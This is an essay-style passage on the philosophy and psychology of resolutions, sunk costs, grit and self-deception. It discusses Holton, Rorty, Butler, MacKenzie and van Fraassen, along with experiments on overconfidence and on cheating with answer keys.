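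A person's earlier judgement may also give them reason to distrust their present one. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement*, a 2021 talk abstract from the University of Kent, suggests that the disagreement between our resolute and irresolute selves sometimes makes it irrational to act on the irresolute judgement. If a woman adds up her accounts after breakfast and gets a different total at three the next morning, she should probably not trust the new one. But if she had found another invoice since breakfast, the new total would be better.

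### When to break a resolution

Holton describes someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and after a day finds the thirst far worse than expected. Holton thinks it is reasonable to revise the resolution at that point, so drinking would not be weak-willed, and carrying on would be stubborn.

People can also reasonably give up a resolution when they learn that they made it for a mistaken reason. A man who resolved to avoid wine while taking a certain drug may later conclude that the two are safe together. Even if he is wrong, Holton would not call him weak-willed unless his craving for wine convinced him.

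McIntyre is stricter about resolve. According to *The varying rationality of weakness of the will* (Messerli, Fink and Reuter, 2022), she holds that people always deserve criticism for failing to be resolute, because it is a defect in how they manage their decisions. But she agrees that breaking a resolution can be rational when other reasons outweigh the case for keeping it. Suppose a man has resolved to finish a marathon and stops at mile twenty because of chest pains. He is right to stop, and it would be odd to say he lacked resolve. McIntyre's criticism would make more sense if he stopped because he was bored and only learned later that his heart was in danger.

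Messerli and colleagues also asked people to judge their own choices. Participants imagined either being offered a favourite pastry while on a diet, or lying on the couch as a favourite film began, with a job application to write. They rated how much they valued each option, said what they would do, and then rated how rational their choice was.

Of the 121 people who chose the pastry or the film, 54 had given the other option a higher value. Only 19 of the 384 who chose the diet or the application had done so. People generally thought themselves less rational when they chose the option they valued less, but which option they chose made a bigger difference. On average, those who stuck to the diet or wrote the application despite valuing the alternative more rated themselves as more rational than those who chose the pastry or the film and valued it more.

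So people seem to call a choice rational partly because they think they ought to make it, even when they value something else more. But the researchers did not ask participants what they ought to do. They assumed that most would favour the diet and the application. The choices were imaginary, and the group with the surprising result had only 19 members. The results are also little evidence about resolutions themselves, because only the pastry story mentioned a plan, and the answers followed the same pattern in both stories.

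### Money already spent

People sometimes stick to a plan because of what they have already spent on it. Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, gives the example of a woman with a $100 opera ticket that she cannot return. On the night, she would rather stay at home, and she would do so if she had found the ticket in the street. If she goes because she paid for it, she is honouring a sunk cost. Economists usually regard this as a mistake because only costs that a decision can still avoid should affect it (Steele 1996). She cannot recover the $100 whether she goes or not.

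But the mistake can be useful. In one version of Doody's example, the woman finds opera boring but wants to want to go. She buys the ticket because she knows she will hate to waste it. Nozick defended honouring sunk costs on the ground that people can use the tendency to bind themselves in this way. The Prindle Institute (2022) adds that a ticket can convince a doubtful friend that its owner will turn up. Buying the ticket may therefore be rational, but that does not show that she reasons well on the night if she goes only to avoid wasting it.

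Thomas Kelly defended some of this behaviour more directly in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his main idea, that present actions can sometimes redeem past ones. If other people have made great sacrifices for a cause, someone might prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain, and a present action can still affect whether they are. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) therefore describes Kelly as defending actions usually called honouring sunk costs, more than honouring sunk costs as such.

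Kelly's idea is more convincing for a hospital that volunteers died trying to build than for a dull evening at the opera. It also does not show that a cause is worth further sacrifices. A general who sends more soldiers into a hopeless battle so that the first ones will not have died in vain may only cause more pointless deaths.

Doody thinks people feel pressure to carry on with something they have paid for when doing so would let them tell a believable and flattering story about themselves. They do not feel bound by every past expense, since nobody burns down their house to get some use out of their fire insurance. If the woman with the opera ticket stays at home, she has to admit that she would have done better never to buy it. If she goes, she can present the purchase as part of a sensible plan. Doody argues that it is reasonable for social creatures to care about this, because others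 need to understand and rely on them. Wanting such a story is a poor reason to spend twenty years in a job one dislikes, though it may be a good reason to sit through one opera.

### Grit after failure

People who have broken many resolutions have to decide how much their record should discourage them. *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?* (Radoilska, 2023) starts from an account of grit by the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul. Morton and Paul think that someone committed to a difficult project may reasonably demand stronger evidence of failure before giving up than an onlooker would. But they make an exception for people short of money or support, for whom a setback that others could absorb might be devastating.

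Radoilska points out that this exception seems to cover people with a long history of akrasia, since their past failures leave them short of inner resources. She thinks the exception would be bad advice for them, because someone who keeps looking for signs of failure will find plenty, lose heart and fail again. Past lapses may also be weaker evidence of inability than they look. If a woman crashes while driving across a frozen lake under gunfire, we should not conclude that she cannot drive. Similarly, a relapse during a very difficult month may be poor evidence of what someone can manage in an easier one.

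Elster shows how correctly predicting that you will abandon a plan can make you abandon it sooner. Suppose a bottle of wine would give its owner a pleasure of 2.75 this year, 5 next year and 9 the year after, and k is 1 per year. Today these prospects are worth 2.75, 2.5 and 3, so he plans to wait two years. Next year, however, he will prefer to drink the wine at once, because that will be worth 5 to him and waiting another year only 4.5. If he does not foresee this change, he will wait a year and then drink it. If he does, he will see that he can only choose between 2.75 and 2.5, and drink it now. Elster says that some alcoholics reason similarly that, since they expect to give in eventually, they may as well do it now.

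One of Radoilska's own cases suggests that grit can also be dangerous. Mr Miller, a fictional patient based on clinical experience, is a company director who drinks too much. After an alarming accident he accepts treatment, including disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink. He does well for months. Then he stops taking the drug, against his psychiatrist's advice, so that he can enjoy his retirement party. He is convinced that he will have no trouble with alcohol once the stress of work is over. He drinks at the party and relapses.

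Radoilska blames the man's relapse on despair, because he treats his first serious setback as conclusive. That may explain why he kept drinking after the party, but he stopped taking disulfiram because he was overconfident. He needed to believe he could stay sober in the long run and to doubt he could get through the party without help. Then he would have had good reason to keep taking the drug and, if he slipped anyway, to start again the next morning.

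## Can self-deception support a person's agency?

Someone with no illusions might never attempt anything as hard as giving up drink. Rorty (1994) argues in *User-Friendly Self-Deception* that our work, friendships and causes would collapse without some self-deception. She also thinks self-deception is dangerous, and recommends an open-eyed ambivalence towards it.

### Habits of not noticing

Rorty defines one variety of self-deception by four conditions. A person is self-deceived about a claim when:

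1. he believes it over a reasonable span of time;
2. he also believes the opposite, or denies that he believes the claim;
3. he recognizes that the claim and its opposite conflict;
4. he denies that his own beliefs conflict, and offers an improbable explanation instead of suspending judgement or finding out which belief is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes one of Rorty's earlier examples. Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist, believes that she does not have cancer, yet she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that hint at a departure. If she told a puzzled colleague that she was only tidying her desk, she would meet the fourth condition. Alfred Mele objects that she may only suspect that she has cancer, which would explain the letters without her also believing it. Rorty accepts that we can only infer such beliefs from what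 a person like Androvna would normally notice and conclude.

Much of what she calls self-deception does not fit the four conditions anyway, because it need not involve any belief. One of her examples is a Roman Catholic who has lost her faith but denies it. The woman rarely insists that she believes, but she goes to Mass and keeps up the rituals, which give her regular occasions to speak and act as a believer. A single absent-minded prayer would not be evidence of anything, but she participates woodenly week after week. We would judge her differently if she admitted her doubts and kept going to Mass in the hope that her faith would return.

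Another example is a nervous new teacher who ignores her students' boredom. Years later she is confident, even self-important, and still doesn't notice that she bores them, though the fear that started the habit is gone. Children can pick up such habits without ever having the fear behind them, by copying parents who ignored their own illnesses.

Other people usually help a person deceive herself. When a frightened traveller sets off on a spiritual retreat, her friends tell her how wonderful it is, and she uses their congratulations to keep her mind off her fear. A gambler who would rather not notice her lover's interest in other people can arrange to meet him at the casino instead of the disco. The gambling will hold her attention, so she does not have to tell herself anything false.

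### Energy, trust and cooperation

Rorty argues that self-deception can benefit people because they naturally have mixed feelings about most of what they do. For example, couples who decide to have children ignore what they know about how parents and children usually get on, and philosophers forget how little philosophy they are willing to read. By submerging their ambivalence, people gain the "energy, verve, style and ease" they need to succeed.

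Self-deception also helps people gain others' trust. Someone who proposes a new curriculum or raises funds for a cause needs support, and people commonly take wholehearted conviction as a sign of reliability. Finally, shared illusions help a society cooperate. Polite talk about the joys of being a mother, a teacher or a friend encourages people to play these roles without the upheaval that would follow if everyone voiced their doubts.

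Pretending can sometimes bring the same benefits as self-deception, since a person who acts confidently may become confident. But Rorty thinks that the old attitude often shows in sarcastic remarks or a guarded manner. A Method actor finds the character's feelings in himself, whereas a very diffident person has little confidence to find and no script to follow. We could instead try to convince everyone that people who admit to mixed feelings are just as reliable, but Rorty regards that as quixotic and thinks we are probably better served by giving in to the demand for wholeheartedness.

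The argument about energy seems too quick, because people can direct their attention without denying anything. A couple can talk honestly about sleepless nights and sulky teenagers, decide to have a child, and then stop dwelling on the drawbacks. Holton's smoker does something similar when he rehearses his resolution without reconsidering it. If we count all selective attention as self-deception, we can easily show that nobody could live without self-deception, but not that anyone needs to avoid an unwelcome truth. Rorty herself observes that we tend to call single-minded attention courage when we admire it and self-deception when we do not.

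A different weakness in her argument about trust is that the trust may be mistaken. Suppose a fundraiser for a village hall has stifled her doubts about the builder. Donors take her enthusiasm as evidence that she has checked his work, and because she is sincere, they cannot catch her in a lie. If her doubts were sound, the trust she has won harms the donors.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* recounts a harsher example from the Victorian writer W. K. Clifford. A shipowner knows that his ship is dilapidated but stifles his doubts and sends it to sea, where it sinks with its passengers. Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe. Even someone who finds that too strict can see that the owner's self-deception comforts him but endangers his passengers.

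### Who gains?

Rorty leaves open whether self-deception benefits the person as a whole. It may, as when someone persuades himself that he can easily change his character and so begins to change it. But some psychologists picture the self as a set of loosely connected subsystems, and on their view the immediate beneficiary is one of these. Suppose that a lawyer's ambition keeps her from noticing how seldom she sees her children. Her career benefits, but she may be worse off overall. Rorty warns that if we are relaxed about self-deception, the most powerful part of a person will prevail, whether or not the best reasons support it.

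Groups can also benefit from self-deception. A president's cabinet, surrounded by assistants and expensive furniture, may agree on bolder memoranda than any member would sign alone. Scientists learn to be conservative about evidence, which serves normal science but makes them prone to deny findings that contradict the dominant theory. A pattern of self-deception can also preserve a society's way of life even though no one started it or benefits from it.

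These differences matter because stable agency belongs to a person. A village may run more smoothly if a mother never admits to herself how much she misses her old job, but that does not make her better at forming aims and acting on them. It may make her worse, since she will not look for work she cannot admit she wants. The social benefits are therefore better evidence for Rorty's claim that self-deception is useful than for the claim that it helps the person who practises it.

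### Why the habit is hard to control

Rorty says a philosopher could in principle work out rules for when self-deception stops being beneficial, for each kind of benefit, beneficiary and length of time. But the person deceiving herself cannot apply these rules while she benefits, because to check whether an illusion was still useful, she would have to examine it as an illusion. Rorty compares self-deception with fear and trust, which are useful partly because they operate automatically and without much discrimination.

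The habit of self-deception also tends to spread. In Rorty's words, self-deception "does not monitor its own use". She worries less about the irrationality of a single occasion than about the habit's later effects. Ignoring a few yawns may get the new teacher through her first term, but she will never learn to teach if she goes on to ignore her colleagues' advice and her students' results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this danger to that of drinking, where an occasional gin and tonic is harmless but a habit can become a debilitating addiction.

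Philosophy Talk's *Self-Deception and Moral Dilemmas* concludes that we should stop judging single cases and ask whether to have a mind prone to self-deception, and it recommends against having one. This is sensible if we can choose, but Rorty thinks we have very little choice. Our habits of thought have usually formed before we notice them.

She proposes two remedies. The first is to keep asking critical questions, such as what is really beneficial and to whom, though she admits that the answers often don't affect what we do. The second is to choose our company carefully. The remedies work better together, because a friend can ask the questions while the person gets on with the project. For example, a novelist who may need to think her draft is brilliant in order to finish it can leave the critical questions to her editor.

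The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that people bind themselves to a community they have authorized to referee their beliefs. This kind of precommitment has the same weakness as Coleridge's plan when he hired a man to keep him from opium, since people choose their own referees and can dismiss them. MacKenzie opens the argument of *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure* with Florence Foster Jenkins, a New York socialite who believed she was an accomplished soprano, although she could not sing in tune. She surrounded herself with flatterers and attributed her terrible reviews to professional jealousy.

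Rorty recognizes that we should avoid charismatic people who might mislead us, but that we also need to hear many different opinions, which self-deception makes us less likely to seek out. She ends up relying partly on luck. Someone who deceives himself may also happen to dislike hypocrisy, and this may stop the habit from spreading.

### The case against self-deception

The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler was much less tolerant of self-deception in *Upon Self-Deceit*. His sermon is about King David, who committed adultery with Bathsheba and had her husband killed. Nearly a year later, the prophet Nathan told David about a rich man who had taken a poor man's only lamb. David angrily said that the rich man must die, and Nathan replied, "Thou art the man." David could judge cruelty well, but he had not applied that judgement to himself.

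Butler explains how people deceive themselves by comparing them to spendthrifts who never look at their accounts. Spendthrifts know generally that their finances are bad, so they avoid the details. When they are ruined, they can truthfully say that they did not know how much they owed. He thinks this is no excuse, because their general knowledge led them to stay ignorant of the details.

Butler thinks people deceive themselves most easily about duties without exact limits. Murder is easy to recognize, but nobody can say precisely where driving a hard bargain becomes oppression, so a landlord can raise the rent year after year and never find the point at which he became cruel. He considers self-deception worse than ordinary vice because it corrupts conscience, which might otherwise have made the person stop.

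This is convincing about David, but it seems too harsh on Florence, who did little harm beyond being unpleasant to listen to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mike Martin takes a middle view, that self-deception which leads to immorality, threatens to do so or supports it is wrong in proportion to the immorality involved. This fits both cases, but people who are deceiving themselves are badly placed to judge how wrong their self-deception is.

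Butler suggests asking what an enemy who knew you well would accuse you of, and which accusation other people would most readily believe. Even if you are innocent, he thinks the accusation points to the part of your character to examine. This improves on Rorty's general advice to ask critical questions, because it helps people choose which questions to ask. The boring teacher might never wonder whether her lessons are dull, but she could probably guess that an enemy would say so.

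Later critics have been more concerned with autonomy. Marcia Baron, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that people who deceive themselves make decisions with inadequate information and gradually damage their ability to form beliefs. Julie Kirsch replies that whether self-deception undermines autonomy depends on the person's values and history. Someone who cares more about happiness than truth, and who deliberately deceives himself to relieve a crippling anxiety, may be exercising his autonomy. Kirsch's point is plausible for one deliberate act. But if Rorty is right about how the habit spreads, a person who chooses to deceive himself once may be unable to choose whether he does it again.

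Pedrini (2012), in *Philosophy of Self-Deception*, summarizes the philosopher Carla Bagnoli's view that self-deception is a practical strategy for keeping the self stable and is continuous with rational ways of doing so. But it protects the self by undermining the person's authority over her own mind. The Catholic who has lost her faith shows what this could mean. Her Sundays and friendships may be as settled as ever, and she might decide to keep them if she faced her loss of faith, but she cannot make that decision while she denies the loss.

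MacKenzie argues that self-deception also stops people from living by their own values. In a personal example, MacKenzie often has a strong desire to watch *The Great British Bakeoff* and a much weaker one to watch the art film *Last Year at Marienbad*, but wants to be the sort of person who appreciates art films. For more than five years, MacKenzie has believed that an evening with *Marienbad* is coming soon. MacKenzie does not identify with the desire to watch *Bakeoff*, and so has no similar illusion about it.

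In this case a second-order preference helps produce the self-deception. MacKenzie wants to want to watch art films, and can go on feeling like a film lover without watching any. Admitting the truth would be uncomfortable, but it might lead MacKenzie to go to the cinema or give up the ambition. Similarly, Florence loved opera, and her illusions led her to turn serious arias into comedy.

A new comedian seems to be a counterexample, since she may have to overrate her chances before she dares to go on stage. MacKenzie replies that if the comedian's confidence makes the performance go well, her belief may have been justified and so not self-deceptive. If the performance would have gone badly however confident she was, she has produced bad comedy, which is what she most wanted to avoid. But MacKenzie accepts that bad performances are often a necessary step towards good ones, and that the comedian's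 self-deception may be worthwhile overall. With that concession, the argument shows only that self-deception has a drawback, which Rorty never denied.

### Trusting without looking away

The comedian might not need to deceive herself if she could go on stage knowing that she may fail. Bas van Fraassen (1985), in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire*, defends this kind of trust, but he first makes self-deception look harder to avoid by arguing that it works by exactly the same means as a rational change of mind.

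When people make a decision, they consider how the world might be, how likely each possibility is, what they could do, and how good or bad the results would be. If every available action seems to lead to misery, they can still escape by changing how they see the situation. They may imagine a new possibility, begin to think it more likely, or change their view of what would count as misery.

Van Fraassen imagines a man who wants only to be reconciled with a former lover, Madame X, and sees no way to achieve it. If he becomes angry and decides that she deserves to be rejected, the outcome he dreaded becomes satisfying. He may be deceiving himself, or he may have finally understood how she treated him. Observers can mistake insight for delusion, as neighbours did when they laughed at people who believed in flying machines. The person himself cannot always tell the two apart at the time, so the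 accusation of self-deception has to come from someone who sees things differently, such as a friend or his own later self.

If that is so, people could come to doubt everything they believe about themselves. Van Fraassen finds a reply in St Augustine's dispute with the ancient sceptics, who argued that evidence never forces us to believe anything about the world. They concluded that we should act on what is probable and avoid full belief, because it only exposes us to disappointment. Augustine accepted their argument about evidence but rejected the conclusion, because a belief can be rational even if the evidence does not compel it. On this view, people who trust a friend or commit to a project beyond what they can prove show courage and need not be irrational.

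Suppose a woman opens a bakery. She knows it could fail, trusts that it will succeed, and goes through her accounts every Friday. She has much of the energy that Rorty attributes to self-deception, but unlike Butler's spendthrifts she is willing to see bad news. This is a useful sign, but not proof, that she is not deceiving herself. As van Fraassen points out, evidence does not come with its importance marked on it, so she could read every figure and still explain away the worst ones.

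Rorty knew of this proposal, but agreed with David Hume that we naturally trust beyond the evidence without deciding to. She could add that a lender may prefer a rival baker who seems to have no doubts. Open trust may therefore win less support than self-deception, but its supporters better understand the risk. Open trust also takes judgement. Van Fraassen says courage may mean holding on to an opinion or giving it up, and he does not think philosophy can tell us which.

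Open trust helps less when the evidence leaves almost no room for hope. MacKenzie discusses a patient with late-stage cancer who believes his illness is not terminal. MacKenzie accepts that the truth may threaten the patient's wellbeing enough to justify the self-deception. Even so, the patient may lose some of his last chances to engage fully with the people and projects he cares about. His belief may help him keep working in his garden, but it may also lead him to put off visiting his brother until the spring.

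## What do experiments show about the benefits of self-deception?

A dying patient who believes he will recover may enjoy his garden more but see less of his brother. Cases like this show that an illusion can both help and harm the same person, but not how often or how much it does either. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure these effects, though some first had to show that people deceive themselves at all.

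### Cold water and healthy hearts

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought the study concerned the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Before the second immersion, the researchers told some students that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told the rest that such people can bear it for less time.

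The students tended to change their tolerance in whichever direction signalled a healthy heart. Holding an arm in cold water does nothing for the heart, so they were producing only a sign of good health. Only nine of the 38 said they had tried to change their tolerance. That makes sense, because the sign is reassuring only to someone who doesn't think he has faked it.

In a second experiment, 315 students imagined supporting one of two parties in an election. Some read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, and others read that it would depend on voters who supported neither party. One student's vote would have the same small effect in both cases. But more students said they would vote in the first case, where they could take their own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky* describes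 the general pattern as acting as if something merely correlated with an outcome could cause it.

The voting study is good evidence that people confuse signs with causes, much as Elster did on his bicycle. It is weak evidence of self-deception, because the students had no unwelcome truth to avoid. The cold-water study is better evidence of self-deception, since the students seem to have acted for a reason they then denied. But some may have been too embarrassed to admit it. Others may have assumed their hearts were healthy, and expecting to bear the cold well or badly may have changed how much it hurt.

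Researchers also disagree about what the cold-water result would mean if taken at face value. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, lists the study among influential work that models self-deception too closely on one person deceiving another. The results could occur without any student believing both that his heart is healthy and that it isn't. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, propose instead that people act partly to send themselves good news.

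Later experiments examined these denials further. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when doing so would be a good sign for the future quality of their skin, but their reports of how hard they had tried shifted in the opposite direction. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, had people move a cursor to dots on a screen as quickly as they could. They told one group that fast movers tend to be more intelligent, and another that slow movers do. When feedback about their speed was vague, the first group moved faster than the second, yet participants denied that the information had affected them. The difference disappeared when the feedback was accurate.

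People therefore seem to need some room for doubt about what they are doing in order to deceive themselves, and even then they may not do so completely. In *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, published in March 2026, people who had received uncertain feedback on their performance still showed deception-like changes in their skin's electrical activity. The researchers speculate that these people had deceived themselves, but also that they may have been telling a partial lie.

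None of these experiments shows that self-deception benefited anyone. A student with a real heart problem who reassured himself by enduring cold water might put off seeing a doctor.

### Feeling better and being liked

In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) reviewed evidence that most people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic. They argued that these "positive illusions" help people to be happy, care about others and work productively. This challenged the assumption, held by many theorists, that mental health requires an accurate view of oneself and the world.

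Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, examined the logic and evidence behind this argument and were not convinced. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited*, replied that their critics had concentrated on three pages of their earlier paper meant only to show that illusions are common, and much rarer among people in low spirits. This is a fair complaint about Colvin and Block's reading, but the pattern in those pages does not show whether illusions keep people cheerful or low spirits destroy illusions.

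The dispute was hard to settle partly because the way researchers measure illusions and happiness can easily bias the result. If they ask people to rate both their abilities and their happiness, someone who overrates her driving may also overrate her happiness, and the illusion will look beneficial. If they rely on other people's ratings, the illusion can look harmful instead. Suppose two women each rate their own leadership at 7 out of 10, while friends rate one of them at 8 and the other at 4. By this measure, the second woman overrates herself by three points. But friends who admire someone's leadership often think well of her generally, and may also rate her as happier. The second woman will then look less happy than the first, even if her illusion has no effect on her mood.

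Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) examined these problems in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, a meta-analysis that combined 299 samples totalling 126,916 people. People with unrealistically positive views of themselves tended to score better on a group of measures covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, and depression. This held for both sexes and across ages and cultures. Such views also predicted how people fared later, so the link probably doesn't exist only because happy people think well of themselves.

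This is the best evidence that illusions improve mood, but many of the studies did not compare people's opinions of themselves with the facts. Some asked people whether they were better than average, but a woman who rates herself a better cook than most may be right. Others measured narcissism or the habit of giving socially desirable answers.

In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the benefits of thinking well of oneself from those of thinking *too* well. Using data from five studies with 2,823 people, they tested six popular hypotheses against each other. They found most support for the view that it helps to have a good opinion of oneself, whether or not the opinion is inflated. If that is right, a bad cook who believes they cook well may get similar comfort from that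 belief as a good cook does, even though the bad cook is mistaken.

Much of the evidence also comes from people's reports of their own wellbeing. The blog Replicability-Index argues that a positive link between self-enhancement and wellbeing is unsurprising in such studies, and that other people's ratings would be more informative. Taylor et al. (2003) used several measures and judges, and reported that self-enhancement went with better mental health. But Replicability-Index points out that the study found no significant correlation when peers rated mental health. Dufner and colleagues defend self-reports by arguing that happiness is largely subjective. That seems reasonable, since a person can be happier than her friends realize, but it leaves the size of the benefit uncertain.

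The effects on relationships are more mixed. Dufner and colleagues found that self-enhancers made a better impression on strangers, but that people who had known them for a long time did not value them more. People who exaggerated their kindness tended to strike others as kind, while people who exaggerated qualities such as competence and assertiveness struck others as having more of these qualities but less warmth. A man who overrates his own brilliance might therefore enjoy his first week in a new job and impress his colleagues, but find a few months later that they don't want to spend time with him.

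### Persuading other people

Rorty thought that self-deception helps people win trust. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers similarly proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively, because sincere confidence is hard to fake. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested whether people deceive themselves for this purpose and whether doing so makes them more persuasive.

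In one experiment, researchers gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. They told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they were in the top two of their group, and could expect to earn most by answering honestly. Those told about the meetings put their chances at 62.0% on average, and the others at 57.8%. Only half of the participants could be in the top two, so both averages show overconfidence, but the motive to persuade increased it.

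The difference was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded one unusually pessimistic person. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%, which makes the result more credible.

To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers changed contestants' confidence without changing their ability. They gave each contestant a hint about their result that was right three times out of four, so some became more or less confident by chance. Each contestant then told the employers, in one sentence, how likely they thought they were to have come in the top two. For every extra percentage point of private confidence, employers rated a contestant's chances about a third of a point higher. Both the number contestants stated and something in their manner seemed to contribute.

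These effects are real but small. Together, they imply that the four extra points of confidence that came from wanting to persuade would raise an employer's estimate by only a little over one point. The meetings also lasted seconds, and employers could not ask questions. In some sessions, the researchers taught employers to spot liars. These employers seemed to respond to real ability and not to confidence, but an error in randomizing the hints makes that result hard to interpret.

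Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring them good news, which helps explain their overconfidence. Butler's spendthrifts similarly avoid the accounts that would worry them.

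In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment, only two of the four contestants in each group could win the prize, so each winner kept someone else from winning. If all four had become equally overconfident, none would have had an advantage, and the employers would have had worse information.

### Seeing the answers

Overconfidence can leave people worse off when nobody else needs persuading. Chance, Norton and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, studied people who had done well on a test because they could see the answers. National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* describes how 76 students took a maths test, half of them with an answer key at the bottom of the page. The students then predicted their scores on a longer test without a key. Those who had seen the answers expected to get 81%, and the others 72%.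 When the researchers had people take a second test, having seen the first set of answers did not improve their scores.

In another version, people could earn up to $20 depending on their score and on how accurately they predicted it. Those who had seen the answers still overestimated their scores, and Mind Hacks' *Downsides of being a convincing liar* (2015) reports that they earned 20% less than the others. When the researchers gave certificates to some participants for their high scores, those who had seen the answers became even more confident.

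In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) gave 71 people four tests of ten questions each. One group had the answers to the first test. Everyone marked their own tests, so they could see how they were doing.

| | Score on Test 1 | Test 2: predicted, actual | Test 3: predicted, actual | Test 4: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to Test 1 | 7.89 | 6.28, 4.94 | 5.72, 5.06 | 5.53, 5.11 |
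| No answers | 4.51 | 5.46, 5.00 | 5.06, 4.77 | 5.03, 4.86 |

The group with the answers overestimated their next score by 1.34 points, but after they had scored below their predictions twice, their predictions were no longer significantly too high. In a second experiment, with 148 people, one group had the answers to the first and third tests. This group overestimated their score again on the fourth test, which suggests that they had not learned to be wary after cheating. But they overestimated it by only about half a point, roughly as much as people without any answers had on Test 2 in the first experiment.

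It is also debatable whether these people deceived themselves. They expected to do worse without the answer key, but underestimated how much worse. Seeing an answer can make people feel that they knew it all along, which is an ordinary memory error that needs no motive. But people who scored higher on a questionnaire about self-deception overestimated themselves more, so motive may have played some part.

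Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *People who cheat on tests accurately predict their performance on future tests*, Undorf, Mah and colleagues ran four experiments after publishing their planned analyses. They found overconfidence in 88 students who took the original tests in classrooms, but not in 90 people who took the tests online. They also found none in two further experiments, with 102 and 214 students, that used easier questions. Combining the results, they calculated that their data on predicted total scores were about 33 times more likely if cheating did not cause overconfidence than if it did.

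This is strong evidence that the effect is unreliable, but it doesn't quite prove that there is no effect. Everyone in the largest experiment had the answers to two tests, so there was no comparison group that had never seen the answers. Because these students generally underestimated themselves, a small boost to their confidence could have gone unnoticed without such a group.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, did find the effect in 47 Chinese students who judged which half of a rectangle contained more dots. Students who had seen answers on a first test predicted they would score 33.8 out of 50 on the next, and the others predicted 27.0, but both groups scored about 20.

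Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, gave 64 students four tests of 20 dot pictures. Without feedback, students who had seen the answers to the first test still overestimated their fourth score by 2.9 points. When the researchers told them after the second and third tests that they had scored below average, the overestimate fell to 0.7 points. The researchers concluded that negative feedback reduces self-deception. But without feedback, students who had never seen any answers also overestimated their fourth score by about 3 points. By the fourth test, most of the error probably came from not knowing how hard the task was, which negative feedback would also correct.

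### Getting started

Overconfidence might still be useful if it led people to try things they would otherwise avoid. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole showed how this could work for someone with present bias.

Suppose a task has an immediate burden of 1 for a woman and a 0.7 chance of bringing her a benefit of 2 later. The average benefit is 1.4, so the task is worth doing. But when the time comes to start, she gives future benefits only 0.6 of their value, so the task seems worth just 0.84 and she declines. If she believes her chance of success is 0.9, the task seems worth 1.08, so she does it and gains 0.4 on average. But if her true chance is only 0.4, the average benefit is 0.8, and the same belief leads her to lose 0.2 on average.

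With these figures, the task is worth doing if her true chance of success is above 0.5, but she will start only if she thinks it is above about 0.83. The illusion helps her when her true chance is between the two. Above 0.83 she would have started anyway, and below 0.5 she would do better not to start. If each of her tasks has a 0.7 or 0.4 chance of success, always believing the chance is 0.9 will benefit her overall as long as more than a third of the tasks have the 0.7 chance. So a habit of optimism can be useful on the whole even if it often leads her to fail.

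She has to keep up the belief, perhaps by avoiding a test that might discourage her or by letting herself forget past failures. These strategies work less well if she knows she uses them. If she realizes that she tends to forget failures, for example, being unable to remember any should not reassure her much. Bénabou and Tirole apply similar reasoning to willpower. Someone who doubts that she will persevere may see no point in starting, so confidence in her self-control can help her begin.

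An accurate belief combined with a small precommitment could work even better than the illusion. Suppose she agrees in advance to forfeit 0.2 if she doesn't do the task. When her chance is 0.7, starting now seems to leave her 0.16 worse off overall, which is better than losing 0.2, so she starts. Because she knows the odds, she can also limit these agreements to tasks that are worth doing. The illusion is more useful to someone who has no way to precommit, or who would never get round to it.

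The test-answer experiments give this theory no direct support, since the more confident groups did not go on to score higher. But scores on a ten-question quiz depend on what people know, not on whether they keep going. Following people through something long and discouraging, such as learning the violin, would be a fairer test.

The evidence fits better with Baumeister's (1989) suggestion that people do best with a slight to moderate distortion, which makes them feel better without the risks of acting on seriously false beliefs. The safe amount must depend on what they are about to do. A woman who slightly overrates her singing may enjoy choir practice more, and perhaps do better at an audition in front of strangers. Friends who hear her every week are unlikely to be fooled for long, and she would need a more accurate opinion of her voice before giving up her job to sing.

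## When does a rationale for a behaviour stop being a justification?

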